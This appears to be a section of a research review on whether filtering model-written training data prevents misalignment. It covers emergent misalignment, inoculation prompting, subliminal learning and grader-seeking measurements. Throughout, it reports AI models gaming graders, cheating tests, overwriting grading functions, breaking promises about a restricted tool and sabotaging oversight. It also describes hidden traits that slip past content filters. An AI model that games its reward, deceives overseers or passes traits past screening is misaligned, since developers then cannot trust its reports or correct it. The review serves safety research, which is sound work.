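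Deleting a prompt changes the apparent reason for what a model does, and experiments on insecure code show how much that reason can affect what a model learns. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security.

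A filter that checked only the code would accept both insecure sets or reject both. Betley and colleagues suggest that the educational request made the difference because it explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). During training, they add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior, and they remove the prompt when people use the model. In one test, they trained a model on math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but almost never in Spanish. They think the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits.

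The hacking experiment did the reverse by deleting the prompt that had told GPT-4o-mini to think about special-casing, which made those thoughts look like the model's own habit. An engineer who generates data under an unusual prompt therefore has a good reason to keep that prompt in the training text, or at least to keep a record of it. The answer-directed traces that Lee and colleagues studied are a similar case.

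But a stated reason may only confine the bad behavior to certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the educational data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with misaligned answer rates of 0.3% to 0.4%.

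Incomplete filtering can hide harm in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string. An engineer who removed most of the bad examples and then tested the model only with ordinary questions could easily conclude that the filter had worked.

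A model that learns to reward hack can also start to misbehave in other ways. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, contains examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work is graded, along with a control set of similar but honest examples. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after training on the hacks but not after training on the control set. It is therefore important to remove demonstrations whose final answers are themselves hacks.

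Training on more realistic hacks seems to have milder effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

The demonstrators in most of these experiments were models instructed to behave badly. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data and found broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned before training or had become slightly incoherent afterward. Ordinary human mistakes may therefore generalize less broadly than the misconduct in these artificial datasets, though a model can still copy the mistakes themselves.

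Screening out harmful content isn't always enough either. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples expressing unusual but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A judge looking for dishonest or dangerous demonstrations would have had no reason to drop these examples.

### Documents that only discuss hacking

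Models can learn about reward hacking without examples of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of fictional documents about Anthropic's Claude models. In one set, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Neither set shows Claude performing a hack. The researchers trained several models on the documents, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners. The table shows the results for two of the most capable models.

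| | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series: hacks | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku base model: hacks | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku base model: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The last column complicates the idea that thinking about reward leads to hacking. The documents in which Claude never hacks made the largest model reason about reward more than four times as often, yet it hacked less. Some of those documents say that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, so a model could reason about reward and still act honestly. A filter that dropped every trace mentioning a grader or a test would remove such reasoning along with the harmful kind, as well as traces in which a programmer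 sensibly questions a wrong test.

Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used a lot of training text, with 92 million tokens of one kind of document and 150 million of the other. Blatant cheating stayed rare. After training on the documents about hacking and some light further training, Haiku tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% for the model that hadn't seen the documents. More realistic later training brought this rate to zero or close to it, but small increases in subtler kinds of hacking sometimes remained.

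Since documents can change how a model evaluates hacking, they might also make hacking less damaging. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. After this training, the model described hacking favorably, defended that view in debates, and rated its own hacks more favorably. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack 103 coding problems with wrong tests.

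The documents didn't prevent broader misalignment. Four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, which included tests of whether the model would resort to blackmail or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A prompt telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment, although Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

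Jose and Stastny's model consistently expressed the intended view of hacking, even under pressure, but its answers didn't predict what it would learn from hacking. Filtering demonstrations by their stated reasons may therefore not control what a model learns from them.

### Whether filtering the reasoning would be enough

The obvious remedy for the increase in reward hacking in the honest-solutions experiment is to drop every trace that considers special-casing. This should help if copied reasoning caused the increase, but filtering by content might leave part of the problem in place if hidden patterns contributed.

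Cloud and colleagues discovered the hidden kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that the model loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers in the right format. They then train a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining responses without the system prompt. The student often comes to name the owl as its favorite animal.

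The procedure closely resembles the hacking experiment. In both, a model produces data under a prompt, a filter removes visible signs of the prompted behavior, and a copy of the same model trains without the prompt. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned teachers passed on misalignment through code and reasoning traces, despite filtering meant to remove the trait. It also cites a study of realistic reward-hacking data in which removing the hacking episodes didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

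Some filters that seem to have failed may have been too weak. In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher with a preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary requests. The filter removed mentions of the country, and a model judge that had been told the target checked for subtler signs. Students still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different model family. But later investigation found hints in the text that people and model judges could often recognize, and a better judge might have removed them.

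Number lists are harder to screen because the signal can be purely statistical. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random according to how often a biased teacher used each number, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In small Pythia models, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference, though in four OLMo models they passed on only 5% to 36%. Someone reading one list at a time would find nothing wrong. An engineer could perhaps detect the bias across thousands of lists, but only by comparing their number frequencies with those in an unbiased model's lists.

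How much of a teacher's trait the student picks up depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. Cloud and colleagues had found that transfer through numbers required a shared base model. Tang and colleagues tested many more pairs and found some transfer, though weaker, between models that shared much less. For each kind of pair, the table gives the share of training runs in which the student favored the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase in those runs.

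| Student compared with teacher | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

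Choosing a teacher from another family therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. These models are tiny by current standards, and a favorite animal is a much simpler trait than a tendency to hack tests, so the percentages may not hold for large coding models.

Training settings matter too. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The students named the cat as their favorite animal 3% of the time when training adjusted all their weights, and 87% of the time when it used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, a common method that limits how the weights can change. Adding more distinct examples also strengthened the effect, so 146 solutions are less likely to carry much of a hidden signal, although solutions with written reasoning contain far more text than short lists of numbers.

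Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores its tokens. The teacher largely determined which kinds of request brought out the misalignment, while the data affected how much of it transferred. An aligned teacher could also restore alignment in a misaligned student. Engineers who use model-written demonstrations therefore need to filter the teacher's output and also test the teacher itself, under the same prompt it will have when it writes the data.

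Deleting all the reasoning would be a more drastic remedy. It would remove any explicit thoughts about hacking, but it can have serious drawbacks, as it did for Shen and colleagues' coding agent. It also might not remove hidden patterns, which can survive even in data made up only of numbers.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning can also produce honest answers for the wrong reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a model that might be what they call reward-seeking, meaning that it does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model will behave well as long as it believes good behavior scores well.

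To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model on fictional documents with opposite claims. One copy learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while its developer prefers ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the developer prefers them).

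If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. It matters that the grader and the developer have opposite preferences, because a model that had learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might also use them to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

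The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. That belief made little difference for the early version.

If an engineer collected the late version's honest attempts as demonstrations, an outcome filter would keep them because the model kept its promise. A process filter probably would too, because the visible conduct was sound. The reasoning might not reveal the motive, since models can act on beliefs about their grader without writing them down, and selecting for clean-looking reasoning can produce reasoning that only looks clean. Changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, can reveal a difference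 that the transcripts don't show.

Højmark and colleagues did not train students on such transcripts, so their results don't show whether imitation would pass on the habit of siding with the grader. But imitation can prepare a model to hack during later reinforcement learning. In experiments with a coding version of Countdown, large models fine-tuned on data with only about 1% cheating ended up cheating almost every time once reinforcement learning rewarded passing tests. This fits the earlier arithmetic on cheats that always pass. The honest-solutions experiment suggests that removing that 1% may not prevent this if the remaining traces still teach the model to consider cheating.
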